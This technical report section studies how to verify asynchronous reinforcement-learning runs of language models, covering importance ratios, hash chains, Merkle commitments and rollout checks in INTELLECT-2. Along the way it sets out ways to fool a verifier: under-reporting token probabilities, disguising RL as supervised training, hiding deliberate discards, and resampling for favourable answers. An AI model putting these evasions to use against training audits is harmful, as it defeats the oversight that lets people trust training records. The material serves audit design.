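In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with actors running on outside contributors' computers. In each round, the actors wrote 16 answers to each of 256 questions, and the learner used these 4,096 answers to make eight updates, with 512 answers in each. Sending out new weights took about 14 minutes, so the actors used weights from two or more rounds earlier.

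The learner computed its own probabilities for the answers because those from the software that generated them were numerically unstable. It used the policy at the start of the step instead of the version that wrote the answers, so that version does not enter the calculation of the ratios. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the asynchrony as "transparent to the trainer", meaning that the learner's code did not have to allow for it. If the learner computes its probabilities once per round, every ratio in the first of the eight updates is exactly 1, and the ratios in the other seven measure how far the learner has moved since the round began.

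A verifier could therefore repeat all eight updates from one checkpoint and the batch, without any old weights. The repeat would match even if a different model had written every answer in the batch, so the project had to check its contributors' rollouts separately, before they reached the learner.

*Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) shows how misleading the logs can be under this convention. Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and sent the learner's weights to the actor only once every 96 updates, so the original model wrote all the answers for the first 96. The learner recomputed the old probabilities and made one update per batch, so every ratio was 1. The logged *clip fraction*, the share of tokens whose ratio fell outside PPO's limits, was zero on every update in all 21 runs of this kind, as it would be in on-policy training.

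In fact, the two policies had diverged widely. Just before the actor received new weights, the average gap between their log-probabilities reached 7 to 9. The old policy thus gave its tokens, on geometric average, 1,100 to 8,100 times the probability the learner gave them. In the three runs, accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell to 10–28%. When Pan instead used the probabilities the actor had recorded, final accuracy was 76–79%.

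A verifier could have re-run any of the failed updates and found the arithmetic correct. The clip fraction would even have seemed to support a false claim that the data was on-policy.

Pan found other mistakes in the same experiments, and a re-run would have exposed some of them. For two variants of a method, the code divided the loss by a different quantity than the one given in the written description. A verifier who programmed the update from the description would have got different weights, but one who ran the developer's code would have repeated the mistake. Also, three runs labelled with different random seeds used the same order of questions because the launch script had overwritten the seed. A verifier could have found this by comparing the logged batches with the order that the declared seeds produce.

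A third mistake concerned the age of the data. A queue was supposed to give the learner a new batch for each update, at a lag of up to 32, but it supplied the first batch 33 times in a row while it filled up. As a result, 100 updates used only 68 different batches. One of the methods ended with a reward of zero in all four runs with this queue, but reached 0.70 with a corrected one. Every lag in the log followed the plan, so a transcript that listed only lags would not have revealed the error. A hash of each batch would have revealed it, because the same hash would have appeared 33 times.

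### When the actor reports them

As in the V-trace example, a wrong probability from the actor can change the update. Suppose the current policy gives a token a probability of 0.25, and the policy version that generated it gave it 0.20. The importance ratio is then 1.25. If the record contains 0.10 instead of 0.20, the computed ratio is 2.5.

The effect depends on the rule. The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies the token's contribution at the learner's first step on the batch, with $\epsilon=0.2$. *Truncated importance sampling*, the correction Pan used, caps the ratio at 2. Masking drops any token whose ratio lies outside a band, here 0.5 to 2.

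| Rule | Record says 0.20 | Record says 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, old probabilities recomputed | 1 | 1 |
| PPO, reported, answer better than expected | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, reported, answer worse than expected | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| V-trace, capped at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Truncated importance sampling | 1.25 | 2 |
| Masking | 1.25 | 0 |
| Decoupled PPO | 1.25 | 2.5 |

PPO ignores the token when the answer was better than expected, because both ratios are above 1.2 and raising the probability further would not increase the clipped objective. PPO sets no upper limit on the ratio when the answer was worse than expected. Jaghouar and colleagues found that very large ratios on such answers destabilised their training, and they capped the ratio at 4.

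Under decoupled PPO, halving a token's reported probability doubles its weight. A developer could therefore strengthen a habit by under-reporting the probabilities of the tokens that express it in high-scoring answers, while keeping the answers genuine and the version labels correct.

Repeating the update would not expose this. As with IMPALA, the verifier would need the old version's weights, which the learner can do without.

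### A rule that needs no record of the old policy

Some researchers want to stop sending the probabilities as well. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ASymPO*, point out that every reported probability must match the exact token and the correct policy version, and must agree numerically with the learner's software. Their rule avoids this work by using only the current policy. For each answer $g$ of $m_g$ tokens, the learner computes the average negative logarithm of its own probabilities,

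$$S_g=-\frac{1}{m_g}\sum_{i=1}^{m_g}\log\pi_\theta(a_{g,i})$$

and divides the answer's loss by this number, which it treats as a constant.

Dividing by $S_g$ corrects an imbalance caused by old answers. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average for all answers to the same question. These advantages add up to zero, so encouragement and discouragement should balance, but the loss multiplies each advantage by $S_g$. Suppose a good answer has an advantage of +0.5 and an $S_g$ of 0.5, and an old, bad answer has an advantage of −0.5 and an $S_g$ of 2, because the current policy would hardly ever write it. The good answer then contributes 0.25 and the bad one −1, so the bad answer dominates. The division restores the contributions to +0.5 and −0.5.

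In tests on three models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, training without any correction collapsed each time. The new rule stayed stable and scored close to GRPO, a version of PPO that received the actors' probabilities. On average across six mathematics tests, the new rule scored 37.0% and GRPO 37.5% with the smallest model, 31.7% and 30.8% with the next, and 45.1% and 45.5% with the largest. Liu and colleagues caution that current probabilities may not contain enough information when the data is very old.

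Under this rule, the actor sends only tokens and rewards. This is simpler for the developer, but it removes the version label and the number that a verifier could test against old weights. The developer would have to keep those records solely for the verifier.

### How asynchronous systems lose the old probabilities

The same weights can give a token two different probabilities, one in the software that generates answers and one in the software that trains the model. The programs round numbers differently and divide the work among GPUs in different ways. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, therefore split the importance ratio in two:

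$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{software}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{lag}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the actor reported, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the training software computes with the same old weights, and $\pi_\theta$ is the current probability. If the three are 0.200, 0.201 and 0.25, the software factor is 1.005, the lag factor is about 1.244, and their product is 1.25.

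Guan and colleagues want the learner to drop any token whose software factor is far from 1, because that suggests a numerical fault. They would apply only PPO's usual limits to the lag factor.

The software factor is also close to what a verifier needs, because it compares the reported probability with the one the old weights give. If the actor had reported 0.10, the factor would be 2.01 instead of 1.005. In some of their experiments, Guan and colleagues dropped tokens whose software factor differed from 1 by more than 0.2% to 0.5%. Stricter limits removed more tokens and slowed learning, so even honestly reported tokens can exceed them. A verifier would have to judge the pattern over many tokens instead of rejecting a record because of one token.

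Calculating either factor requires $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and asynchronous systems often cannot supply it. By the time an answer reaches the learner, the learner has moved on to newer weights and may have discarded the old ones. An answer that several versions wrote needs several sets of old weights. (The *logits* in the paper's title are the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities.)

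Developers often substitute a policy somewhere between the old one and the current one. A common substitute mixes the logarithms of the two known probabilities:

$$\log\pi_{\text{mix}}=\alpha\log\mu_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_\theta$$

With $r=\pi_\theta/\mu_{\text{old}}$, the software factor then becomes $r^{1-\alpha}$ and the lag factor $r^{\alpha}$. Both are powers of a ratio the learner already had, so the substitute adds no information about the old weights. With $\alpha=0.5$ and a ratio of 1.25, both factors are 1.12, although the true values are 1.005 and 1.244. A false report of 0.10 would make both factors 1.58, but so would an honest report for a token whose probability had risen by a factor of 2.5. A verifier with only these logs could not distinguish the false report from ordinary lag.

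### Three ways to keep them

Guan and colleagues describe three ways to obtain the exact probabilities.

1. **Stored snapshots.** The developer keeps the weights of recent versions and reloads the right one when an answer arrives.
2. **A dedicated model.** Separate GPUs compute the old probabilities while the learner continues training.
3. **Interrupting generation.** Before each update, the system stops the actors, collects their unfinished answers and computes the probabilities with the outgoing version. It then updates the weights and lets the actors continue.

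Snapshot overhead was measured while training agents based on a 4-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, with a lag of at most three versions. Five snapshots took up 40 GB of memory for the smaller model and 76 GB for the larger one. In a detailed log, the whole procedure added 95 seconds per step for the smaller model and 178 for the larger, and much of that time went to running the old models. Both runs ended early when the software crashed, after 77 steps for the smaller model and 11 for the larger. It is unclear from the logs whether the snapshots caused the crashes.

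For the dedicated model, the result depended on how the GPUs were divided. One division cut the total time for computing old probabilities and updating the weights from 305 to 284 seconds, while another increased it from 237 to 254. Interrupting generation requires no stored weights, but it makes the actors wait. Guan and colleagues give no measurements for this method.

These methods are equally exact for the learner but differ in how useful they are to a verifier. Interrupting generation leaves only a number that the developer computed, and the weights used to compute it are gone. A dedicated model holds the old weights for a while, but the verifier benefits only if the developer saves them. The developer can put snapshots straight into the transcript, although a training system would normally delete them once all the answers that depend on them are finished.

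Because exact recovery is expensive, Guan and colleagues recommend an approximation, which builds on work by Hilton and colleagues. The system keeps a moving average of the learner's weights,

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}^{(t)}=\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{t}\beta^{\,t-k}\,\theta^{(k)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{t}\beta^{\,t-k}}$$

where $\theta^{(k)}$ stands for the weights after update $k$, and $\beta$, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly old versions fade. They choose $\beta$ so that the average sits near the middle of the range of versions still in use. If fewer than 90% of tokens pass the filters, the system resets the average to the current weights. Without resets, one run ended up discarding about 97% of its tokens. Two or three resets were enough to prevent this.

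The table gives success rates on two sets of customer-service tasks, one in retail and one in deliveries. "Available version" means the learner used whichever policy it had at hand instead of the old one.

| Source of the old probabilities | 4B, retail | 4B, delivery | 30B, retail | 30B, delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available version | 64.0% | 19.6% | 65.4% | 25.9% |
| Mixture of old and current | 64.4% | 19.1% | 65.8% | 20.7% |
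| Moving average | 65.7% | 25.9% | 67.8% | 28.5% |
| Exact, from snapshots | 66.2% | 27.3% | 69.7% | 30.7% |

Exact probabilities gave the best result in each of these columns, so a developer has some reason of its own to keep old versions. But the moving average gave most of the benefit with a fifth of the memory, and on airline tasks the larger model did slightly better with it, at 60% against 59%. In a direct comparison, the moving average added 34 seconds for the larger model, while snapshots added 150. Commercial pressure alone will therefore probably not lead developers to keep the weights that a verifier needs.

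The moving average also makes the update harder to re-run. The learner's update depends on the averaged weights, so the verifier needs either a saved copy of them or every version of the weights since the last reset. No actor ever sampled from the averaged weights, so they provide no evidence of where an answer came from.

### Replaying a whole run

If a developer has kept every batch but few checkpoints, a verifier might try to repeat the entire run from the original weights. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* reports such an experiment. In the main set-up, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 1,000 updates, each with 4,096 answers (16 to each of 256 questions), and saved all the answers and rewards. They then applied the same update rule to a fresh copy of the starting model, using the same batches in the same order.

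The copy's accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose at first, then fell almost to zero by update 100. With truncated importance sampling, its accuracy followed the original's until about update 600, then dropped sharply and only partly recovered.

If every calculation had been exact, the copy would have followed the original perfectly. The collapse began with small differences, perhaps from hardware noise, which the update rule can magnify. For one question, the rule pushes the copy $\hat\pi$ in the direction that increases

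$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi)+D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$$

multiplied by a positive factor that depends on the question. Here $\pi$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi^{+}$ is the distribution of its correct answers. The first term draws the copy towards the correct answers. The second pushes it away from the policy that it should be following.

The second term comes from subtracting the average reward, which is harmless in on-policy training. Take a question with only two possible answers, X and Y. Suppose the original gives X a probability of $q$, the copy gives it $\hat q$, and the average reward is $\bar r$. Averaged over the original's answers, subtracting $\bar r$ pushes the copy's score for X by

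$$-\bar r\,(q-\hat q)$$

If the two probabilities are equal, the push is zero. If $q$ is 0.60, $\hat q$ is 0.59 and $\bar r$ is 0.5, the push is −0.005, which lowers the copy's probability further. If $\hat q$ is 0.61, the push is +0.005, which raises it. Either way, the next update starts from a larger gap. In a second experiment with a 360-million-parameter model, the divergence between copy and original grew by several orders of magnitude.

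Jia and colleagues had already found that repeating a whole run of ordinary training produced very different weights. In reinforcement learning, the copy may also lose the original's skill, so a verifier who replayed the whole run could wrongly conclude that an honest developer had invented the record. Re-running short segments, as in proof-of-learning, is safer because each segment starts from a stored checkpoint, so errors cannot build up from one segment to the next. The experiment did not test such restarts, so it does not show how long a segment can safely be. But the collapse within 100 updates suggests that checkpoints need to be much closer together than that, unless the verifier can reproduce the developer's calculations almost exactly.

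### A correct record of the wrong stage

In a much simpler approach, the same researchers ignored the rewards and trained a fresh copy of the model to imitate all the saved answers, right and wrong, with one update per batch in the original order. This time the copy followed the original's learning curve closely. On four tests, the gap between their scores averaged 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points over the course of training. Imitation pulls the copy towards the policy that wrote each batch, so it corrects small differences instead of magnifying them.

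The order mattered because the copy tends to resemble whichever policy produced the batch it last trained on. With the order reversed, accuracy on the mathematics test rose from 57% to about 70% in the first 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the copy reached the earliest answers. A shuffled order gave results in between.

Training on the last batch alone was often enough to nearly match the full run. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the starting model with repeated passes over the final 4,096 answers, a thousandth of all those written during the run. On two mathematics tests and a set of logic puzzles, the copy scored within one percentage point of the model from the full run. On the puzzles, the starting model had scored 72 points lower than that model.

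There were exceptions. The 360-million-parameter model was 5.2 points short after training on the last batch, and needed the last 50 batches to reduce the gap to 0.9. On a maze task, the original solved 25.2% of mazes at the first attempt, while a copy trained on the last batch solved 15.7%. Training on the last ten batches raised this to 24.7%.

This gives a developer a way to pass off the results of reinforcement learning as ordinary supervised training. The developer runs 1,000 updates of reinforcement learning without showing the verifier and keeps the last batch. It then trains a fresh copy on those 4,096 answers and submits a transcript of only the second run. The dataset is complete before the second run starts, so the developer can publish its hash in advance and let the hash determine the order of the training data. Every segment passes when the verifier repeats it. The transcript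 would also comply with a rule like the one Shavit envisaged, which limits the share of training steps that use reinforcement learning, because it shows no such steps.

A model can learn from answers saved from a different model, or from more than one run. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's saved answers did about as well on two mathematics tests as one trained on new answers from the finished larger model. In another experiment, a single copy learned from the final batches of two separate runs, one in mathematics and one in logic puzzles. It scored 70.8% on the main mathematics test, the same as the mathematics specialist, and 68.3% on the puzzles, compared with 69.7% for the puzzle specialist.

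The supervised transcript would be accurate about everything it covered, but as with the stored answers in RLEP, only a transcript of the earlier runs could show where the data came from.

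## What would a transcript have to record to tie each update to its policies?

A transcript would have to record the weights of every policy version, the text each version generated, and everything that happened to that text before the learner used it. As of December 2026, no published protocol appears to do this for asynchronous reinforcement learning.

The closest work uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) sorts existing systems into three classes: those that prove a particular model produced an output, those that prove training steps followed the declared rule, and those that prove a property of a whole run, such as its privacy. Proofs about outputs could cover rollouts and proofs about training steps could cover updates, but none of the classes connects a rollout to the update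 that used it.

### The nearest published design

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their protocol for pre-training. It works as follows.

1. Before the run, the developer publishes one hash that covers the training procedure, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six blocks of intermediate results from each layer of the model, and the developer publishes the hashes.
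3. The developer keeps the weights from recent steps.
4. An auditor chooses steps at random, and places to look within them. The developer re-runs each chosen step and proves that the values there match the published hashes and follow from the declared arithmetic.

(A device on the network also hashes the traffic between machines, as an independent witness.)

The protocol is still only a design. Its designers estimate that it would add 2–10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model. Most of that comes from making GPUs repeat their calculations exactly, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6–8.2% in their measurements. Proving one operation would cost about $12, and proving a complete step about $14,000. When they wrote, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. In *Postdoc work on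 building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, an application on the funding site Manifund, one of the three designers expects that if the work fails, the most likely reason will be that robust protocols cost too much and attackers can break the affordable ones.

For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list five extensions:

- The developer commits to the random seeds and sampling settings for the rollouts.
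- The proof checks that the stored answers are the ones the committed policy produces with those seeds.
- The developer commits to the frozen reference model that some methods use to keep the policy from drifting.
- The developer commits to the reward program or, if the reward comes from a trained model, to that model's own training run.
- The proof checks for each sampled token whether PPO's clipping applied.

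They suggest starting with mathematics and code, where a simple program can assign the reward.

The list assumes that a single committed policy generates each answer, so that the policy and the seed determine the text. It does not cover asynchronous training in which the weights change partway through an answer. If version 8 arrives after token 40 in the original run and after token 41 in a repeat, different weights generate token 41, and the two answers may differ from there on. The proof would also need to specify which versions generated the answer and at which token each took over.

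### Hash chains, Merkle trees and random checks

A *hash chain* fixes the order of a series of records. In the protocol of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the entry for step $t$ is

$$c_t=H(c_{t-1}\,\|\,R_t\,\|\,n_t\,\|\,t)$$

where $R_t$ is a hash of the weights after that step and $n_t$ is a fingerprint of the network traffic. Each entry includes the one before it, so altering step 3 would change every later entry. Once the developer has published $c_{100}$, it can no longer alter, insert or remove anything in the first 100 steps without detection.

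A *Merkle tree* lets the developer reveal one item from a large set and prove that it belongs there. For four items with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the developer publishes only the root,

$$R=H\big(H(h_1\|h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3\|h_4)\big)$$

To show that item 3 is in the set, the developer provides the item, $h_4$ and $H(h_1\|h_2)$. The verifier computes the root from these and compares it with the published one. Doubling the number of items adds one hash to the proof. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run with more than 100 million rollouts. Proving that one rollout belonged to a set of 100 million would take 27 hashes, less than a kilobyte. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed signed hash trees for training records, so that a verifier could check part of a run.

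The developer must commit to the record before learning which parts the verifier will check. Otherwise it could train honestly in those parts and cheat in the rest. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking rented training, the provider posts Merkle roots of its saved states before anyone draws the intervals to audit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also have the auditor commit to a random seed before training, and reveal it only after signing the last entry in the developer's chain. The seed determines which steps to check, so the auditor cannot change the selection after seeing the record.

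If a fraction $f$ of the steps is false and the verifier checks $k$ of them at random, the probability of missing every false step is about $(1-f)^k$. If 1% of the steps are false and the verifier checks 1,000, that probability is about 0.00004. Random checks are much worse at finding a single false step. In a run of 1,000 updates, a verifier who checks 100 would miss it nine times out of ten.

In reinforcement learning, the developer should also publish the hash of each stretch of text as soon as the actor finishes it. A developer that waits until the learner takes the batch can forge text to suit the weights that the batch will change. Lag can restore some of the protection that an advance commitment gives in pre-training. If version 7 generates text for the update of version 9, publishing the hash immediately fixes the text before version 9 exists. But consecutive versions are so similar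 that a developer could forge text to suit version 7's weights, and it would nearly suit version 9's. The developer can also still choose which of the committed texts to use.

### A record for asynchronous training

The table combines known components into a record format. The combination is a construction rather than a published protocol, and it remains untested.

| Record | Contents | When the developer commits | Claim it supports |
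|---|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Hash of the weights and of the learner's full state | Before any actor loads the version | Correct update, stated versions |
| Token span | Version hash, tokens and positions, reported probabilities, seed and sampling settings, prompt, environment's replies, link to the previous span | When the span ends | Stated versions |
| Reward | Score, hash of the reward program or model | When the program assigns the score | Correct update |
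| Batch | Merkle root of the span and reward records in order, versions before and after the update | List before the update, new version after it | Correct update |
| Event log | Starts, finishes, cuts, queue entries, buffer draws, deletions and discards | As each event happens | No hidden selection |

**Policy versions.** Senghaas and colleagues label gradients, weights and rollouts with a step number. A number is enough to run the system, but the developer could later attach the label "version 7" to different weights, which a hash of the weights would prevent. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a system that already sends a hash with each new version. Every actor compares it with a hash of the weights it has loaded.

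Reflection AI, like some other developers, already records which policy version generated each token, for the learner to use. It also records which tokens the actor could choose from. Its actors use *nucleus sampling*, which keeps the most probable tokens until they cover 99% of the probability (the nucleus), discards the rest and rescales. A token with a probability of 0.495 might then have a probability of 0.5. A verifier who ignored the rescaling would find small errors in an accurate record. The verifier can also use the nucleus to check the recorded policy version, because version 7, for example, cannot have generated a token well outside its own nucleus.

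**Rewards.** Each reward record has to identify the judge and instructions that produced it, because a hash of the reward program at the start of the run may not be enough. Reflection AI changed its mixture of tasks five times during a run. It also used a judge model to detect answers that passed the tests by cheating, and updated the judge's instructions as new ways to cheat appeared. The same answer could therefore earn different rewards in different weeks.

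**Batches.** *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a hash chain for supervised training. Each entry covers the previous entry, the change in the weights, the step size and a commitment to the batch. For reinforcement learning, that commitment could be the Merkle root of the batch's span and reward records. Each span record contains the hash of a policy version, so the entry would tie the update to its data and to the policy versions that the developer says generated the data.

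If the transcript records which policy version wrote each span, a verifier can check a declared limit on lag by subtracting that version number from the number of the version being updated. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that limits this lag to $K$ versions. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) uses training logs to confirm the actual lags in its experiments. If training draws from a replay buffer, the transcript must also record the priorities and random numbers used for each draw.

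### One update, worked through

Suppose the system requests four answers to "What is 17 × 24?" and requires at least three before it trains on the question. Actors load new weights partway through an answer. The learner uses the answers to update version 9 of the weights.

| Rollout | Versions and tokens | Answer | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Version 7: 1–40; version 8: 41–90 | 408 | 1 | Used |
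| B | Version 8: 1–60 | 398 | 0 | Used |
| C | Version 8: 1–30; version 9: 31–70 | 418 | 0 | Used |
| D | Version 7: 1–50; version 8: 51–300 | None | None | Discarded at the deadline |

The event log lists what happened in order.

| Entry | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The controller sends out the question with four numbered slots and a seed for each |
| 2 | Actors running version 7 start A and D |
| 3 | Actors load version 8, which ends the first spans of A and D; B and C start |
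| 4 | A and B finish and enter the queue |
| 5 | D reaches its deadline and the system discards it |
| 6 | The actor writing C loads version 9, which ends C's first span |
| 7 | C finishes and enters the queue |
| 8 | The learner takes A, B and C |
| 9 | The learner publishes the hash of version 10 |

A verifier who selects this update would make these checks.

1. **The log.** Recompute the hash chain and compare it with the published entries. Confirm that each of the four slots has a start and an end.
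2. **The versions.** Load the stored weights for versions 7 to 10 and compare their hashes with the published ones.
3. **Rollout A.** Run version 7 on the question and compare its probabilities for tokens 1–40 with the reported ones. Do the same with version 8 for tokens 41–90, using version 7's key-value cache if the actor kept it. Then repeat the random draws with the recorded seed and run the reward program on the answer.
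4. **Rollout B.** Make the same checks with version 8 alone.
5. **Rollout C.** Make the same checks with version 8 for the first 30 tokens and version 9 for the rest.
6. **Rollout D.** Check its two spans against versions 7 and 8. Confirm that the text contains no finished answer, that the deadline rule applied, and that neither span is in the batch.
7. **The update.** Rebuild the batch's Merkle root from the reward records and the five spans of A, B and C. Repeat the update from version 9 and compare the result with version 10, within the tolerance for hardware noise.

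Even when the record is honest, rounding differences will occasionally give the verifier a different token when it repeats a draw. It should therefore continue from the recorded token each time and count the mismatches instead of rejecting the rollout at the first one.

The probability checks will probably catch an outside model more easily than a neighbouring version. Reflection AI measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy that sampled the tokens and the one being trained. It was 0.000087 per token just after a restart, when both used the same weights, and 0.00022 during normal training, when tokens were five versions old on average. So there is a small mismatch even with the correct version, and five versions of lag add little to it. If the log recorded the switch in rollout A at token 30 instead of 40, ten tokens would probably be too few to reveal the error. The error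 would also usually do little harm, because neighbouring versions differ so little.

Rollout D affects the update even though the learner never trains on it. Without D, the average reward is 1/3, so A's factor in the simple update formula is +0.67 and the factors for B and C are −0.33. If D had finished, A's factor would have been +0.5 if D's answer was right and +0.75 if it was wrong. The verifier therefore needs a reason for the discard as well as proof that D is absent from the batch. To rule out later use, the verifier could use Liu and Sharma's system, which answers queries about whether a given sample was used anywhere in training.

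### Why omissions are the hardest to exclude

As with a replay buffer, the verifier can test only what the record contains. A hash chain lets the verifier detect entries removed after publication, but not events that were never recorded. If the developer generates a fifth answer, E, on a spare machine, dislikes the result and deletes it without recording it, the chain is still intact.

Assigning the seeds in advance would help. The developer could derive the seed for answer $i$ to question $q$ as

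$$\text{seed}(q,i)=H(\rho\,\|\,q\,\|\,i)$$

where $\rho$ is a random number that the verifier supplies at the start and $q$ is the question's number in a committed list. A question with four slots then has only four valid seeds. A developer who secretly samples forty answers and keeps the four most flattering would have to pass off answers from other seeds as the official ones, and most of the repeated draws would not match.

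Asynchronous training would still let the developer get around this. The developer could generate answer C several times with its official seed, loading version 9 after token 20 in one attempt, token 25 in the next and token 30 in a third. The tokens between those points would come from different weights, so the answers could differ. The developer could then keep the one it liked, which would pass both the probability check and the seed check. To prevent this, the developer would have to load weights on a fixed schedule, or someone else would have to record when each actor loaded them. A fixed schedule would remove some of the flexibility that makes asynchronous training fast.

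A developer could hide dishonest discards among legitimate ones. In the run that Reflection AI describes, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about 2% took more than an hour. In roughly one training step in five, at least one rollout had taken more than six hours. The system discarded rollouts that passed a deadline, which varied by task, and dropped a whole group when too few of its rollouts finished. With 100 million rollouts, 2% is two million, so a few thousand deliberate discards could go unnoticed among the slow ones.

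The type of rule determines how well a verifier can check a discard. A token limit is easy to check from the stored text. A time limit depends on a clock, and a developer who controls the machines could slow down an unwanted answer until it missed the deadline. Yao and colleagues cut unfinished answers using a rule that is more complicated than a deadline but easier to verify, because it depends on the probabilities that two policy versions give to the text. A verifier who has both versions and the deleted words can recompute where the cut should fall.

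The developer should therefore store discarded text as well as the text it used. The verifier could then compare the two and check, for instance, whether the discarded answers flattered the user less often than the ones the learner received. The developer would need to explain a large difference even if the log gave an acceptable reason for every discard.

### How much must the developer store?

Each version of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 GB at two bytes per weight, so 100 versions take about 81 TB. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider that modest compared with the storage large training clusters already have. A run of 1,000 updates would need about 810 TB if the developer kept every version in full.

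A *rolling window* limits how many versions the developer must store. For example, the developer might keep the last 100 versions and delete older ones after the verifier has checked them. In the variant that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe, the auditor commits to a new random seed before each window and reveals it once the developer has fixed that window's record. The developer must then answer the challenges before deleting anything. If it cannot produce a selected item, the auditor rejects the record rather than choosing another item. Otherwise, the developer could claim to have lost any item that would expose it.

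Off-policy data makes the window longer. If the lag can reach 8, checking 100 updates requires about 108 versions of the weights, or 87 TB. With a large replay buffer, the lag can reach thousands of versions. In a league, an opponent frozen early in the run may still be playing at the end, so the developer would have to keep its weights after they leave the window.

Storing only the weights that changed saves much more space. Miahi and Belilovsky compared consecutive policy versions in models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that about 99% of the weights were exactly the same after each update, and more than 98% were unchanged over eight updates.

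This happens because actors use weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format that rounds heavily. A weight of 0.1 has to move by roughly 0.0004 before its rounded value changes, while a typical update in these experiments moved it by about 0.000003. The learner keeps a more precise copy, where small changes add up until they alter the rounded value.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, the compressed changes took about 108 MB per update, compared with 14 GB for a full copy. The system stores each changed weight's new value instead of the difference from the old one, so rebuilding a version requires only copying, which introduces no rounding errors. In the tests, every version that the actors rebuilt matched its hash.

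In the table, the same ratio gives about 6.2 GB of changes per update for a 405-billion-parameter model. The third method also saves a full copy every 100 updates, so a verifier never has to apply more than about 100 sets of changes to rebuild a version.

| Method | 100 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Every version in full | 81 TB | 810 TB |
| Rolling window of 100 versions | 81 TB | 81 TB |
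| Changes, with a full copy every 100 updates | 1.4 TB | 14 TB |

The figures in the last row are extrapolated, since the largest model measured had 7 billion parameters. The savings depend on the low learning rates common in reinforcement learning, because larger steps change more of the rounded weights. But even if ten times as many weights changed, storing the changes would take far less space than storing full copies. A developer who now deletes old versions to save space could probably keep them all by storing only the changes.

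These compact versions are enough to check rollouts, because they contain exactly the weights that the actors used. To repeat an update, the verifier needs the learner's full-precision copy of the weights and the two running averages that Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps for each weight. At four bytes for each of these three numbers, the full state of a 405-billion-parameter model takes 4.9 TB. Saving it every ten updates would take 49 TB per 100 updates, against 1.4 TB for the compact versions, so checking the learner's arithmetic would take about 35 times as much storage as checking which policy generated the data.

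The rollout records also take space. A batch of 2,048 answers of 32,000 tokens each contains about 66 million tokens, or about 0.5 GB at eight bytes for each token and its probability. Mixture-of-experts models need more when the learner reuses the router's choices from generation, as it does at Reflection AI and DeepSeek. If a model has 50 mixture-of-experts layers and each layer sends a token to eight of 256 experts, the choices take 400 bytes per token, or 26 GB per batch before compression. That could be more than the changes to the weights take.

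## Have rollouts been checked against a policy version in running systems?

At least two projects have checked rollouts against a policy version during training. INTELLECT-2 trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025 on rollouts from outside contributors, and grail-v0 trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a public network of paid contributors. Both projects ran the learner themselves but did not control the actors. A contributor could save money by running a smaller model, or skip a long download by keeping an old version, so the projects needed evidence of which model and version had produced each rollout.

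### INTELLECT-2

In the system that Jaghouar and colleagues describe, a file of rollouts goes through five steps.

1. The contributor's machine asks a server for the step counter, which gives the earliest training step that still lacks rollouts.
2. The machine downloads the policy's weights in pieces from relay servers, joins them and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result. If this differs from the hash that the training cluster published, the machine discards the copy and tries the next version, because a second download would probably finish too late.
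3. A seed determines which questions the machine must answer.
4. The machine writes the answers, computes a fingerprint of the model's internal state for every 32 tokens, and uploads everything.
5. A validator run by the project checks the file. The learner reads only accepted files, and a contributor whose file fails pays a penalty and loses its place in the pool.

The seed comes from a simple formula:

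$$\text{seed}=\text{contributor's address}\times\text{step}+\text{files already submitted for this step}$$

With an address of 1,000, the first file for step 7 has the seed 7,000 and the second has 7,001. The validator repeats the calculation and compares the questions, so contributors cannot pick easy ones. But the seed does not fix the random draws that produce the tokens, so a contributor could answer the assigned question several times and upload the answer it preferred.

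Rewards were checked less strictly. Contributors' machines ran the tests on code answers, and the only check on reported rewards that Jaghouar and colleagues describe is that they fall within set limits. A contributor who reported a reward of 1 for a wrong answer would apparently have passed that check.

The relay servers kept only the last five policy versions, each about 62 GB. The learner took 21 or 22 minutes per step, so the relays deleted each version within about two hours. That was long enough for validators who checked files as they arrived, but an inspector checking a week later would need copies saved elsewhere.

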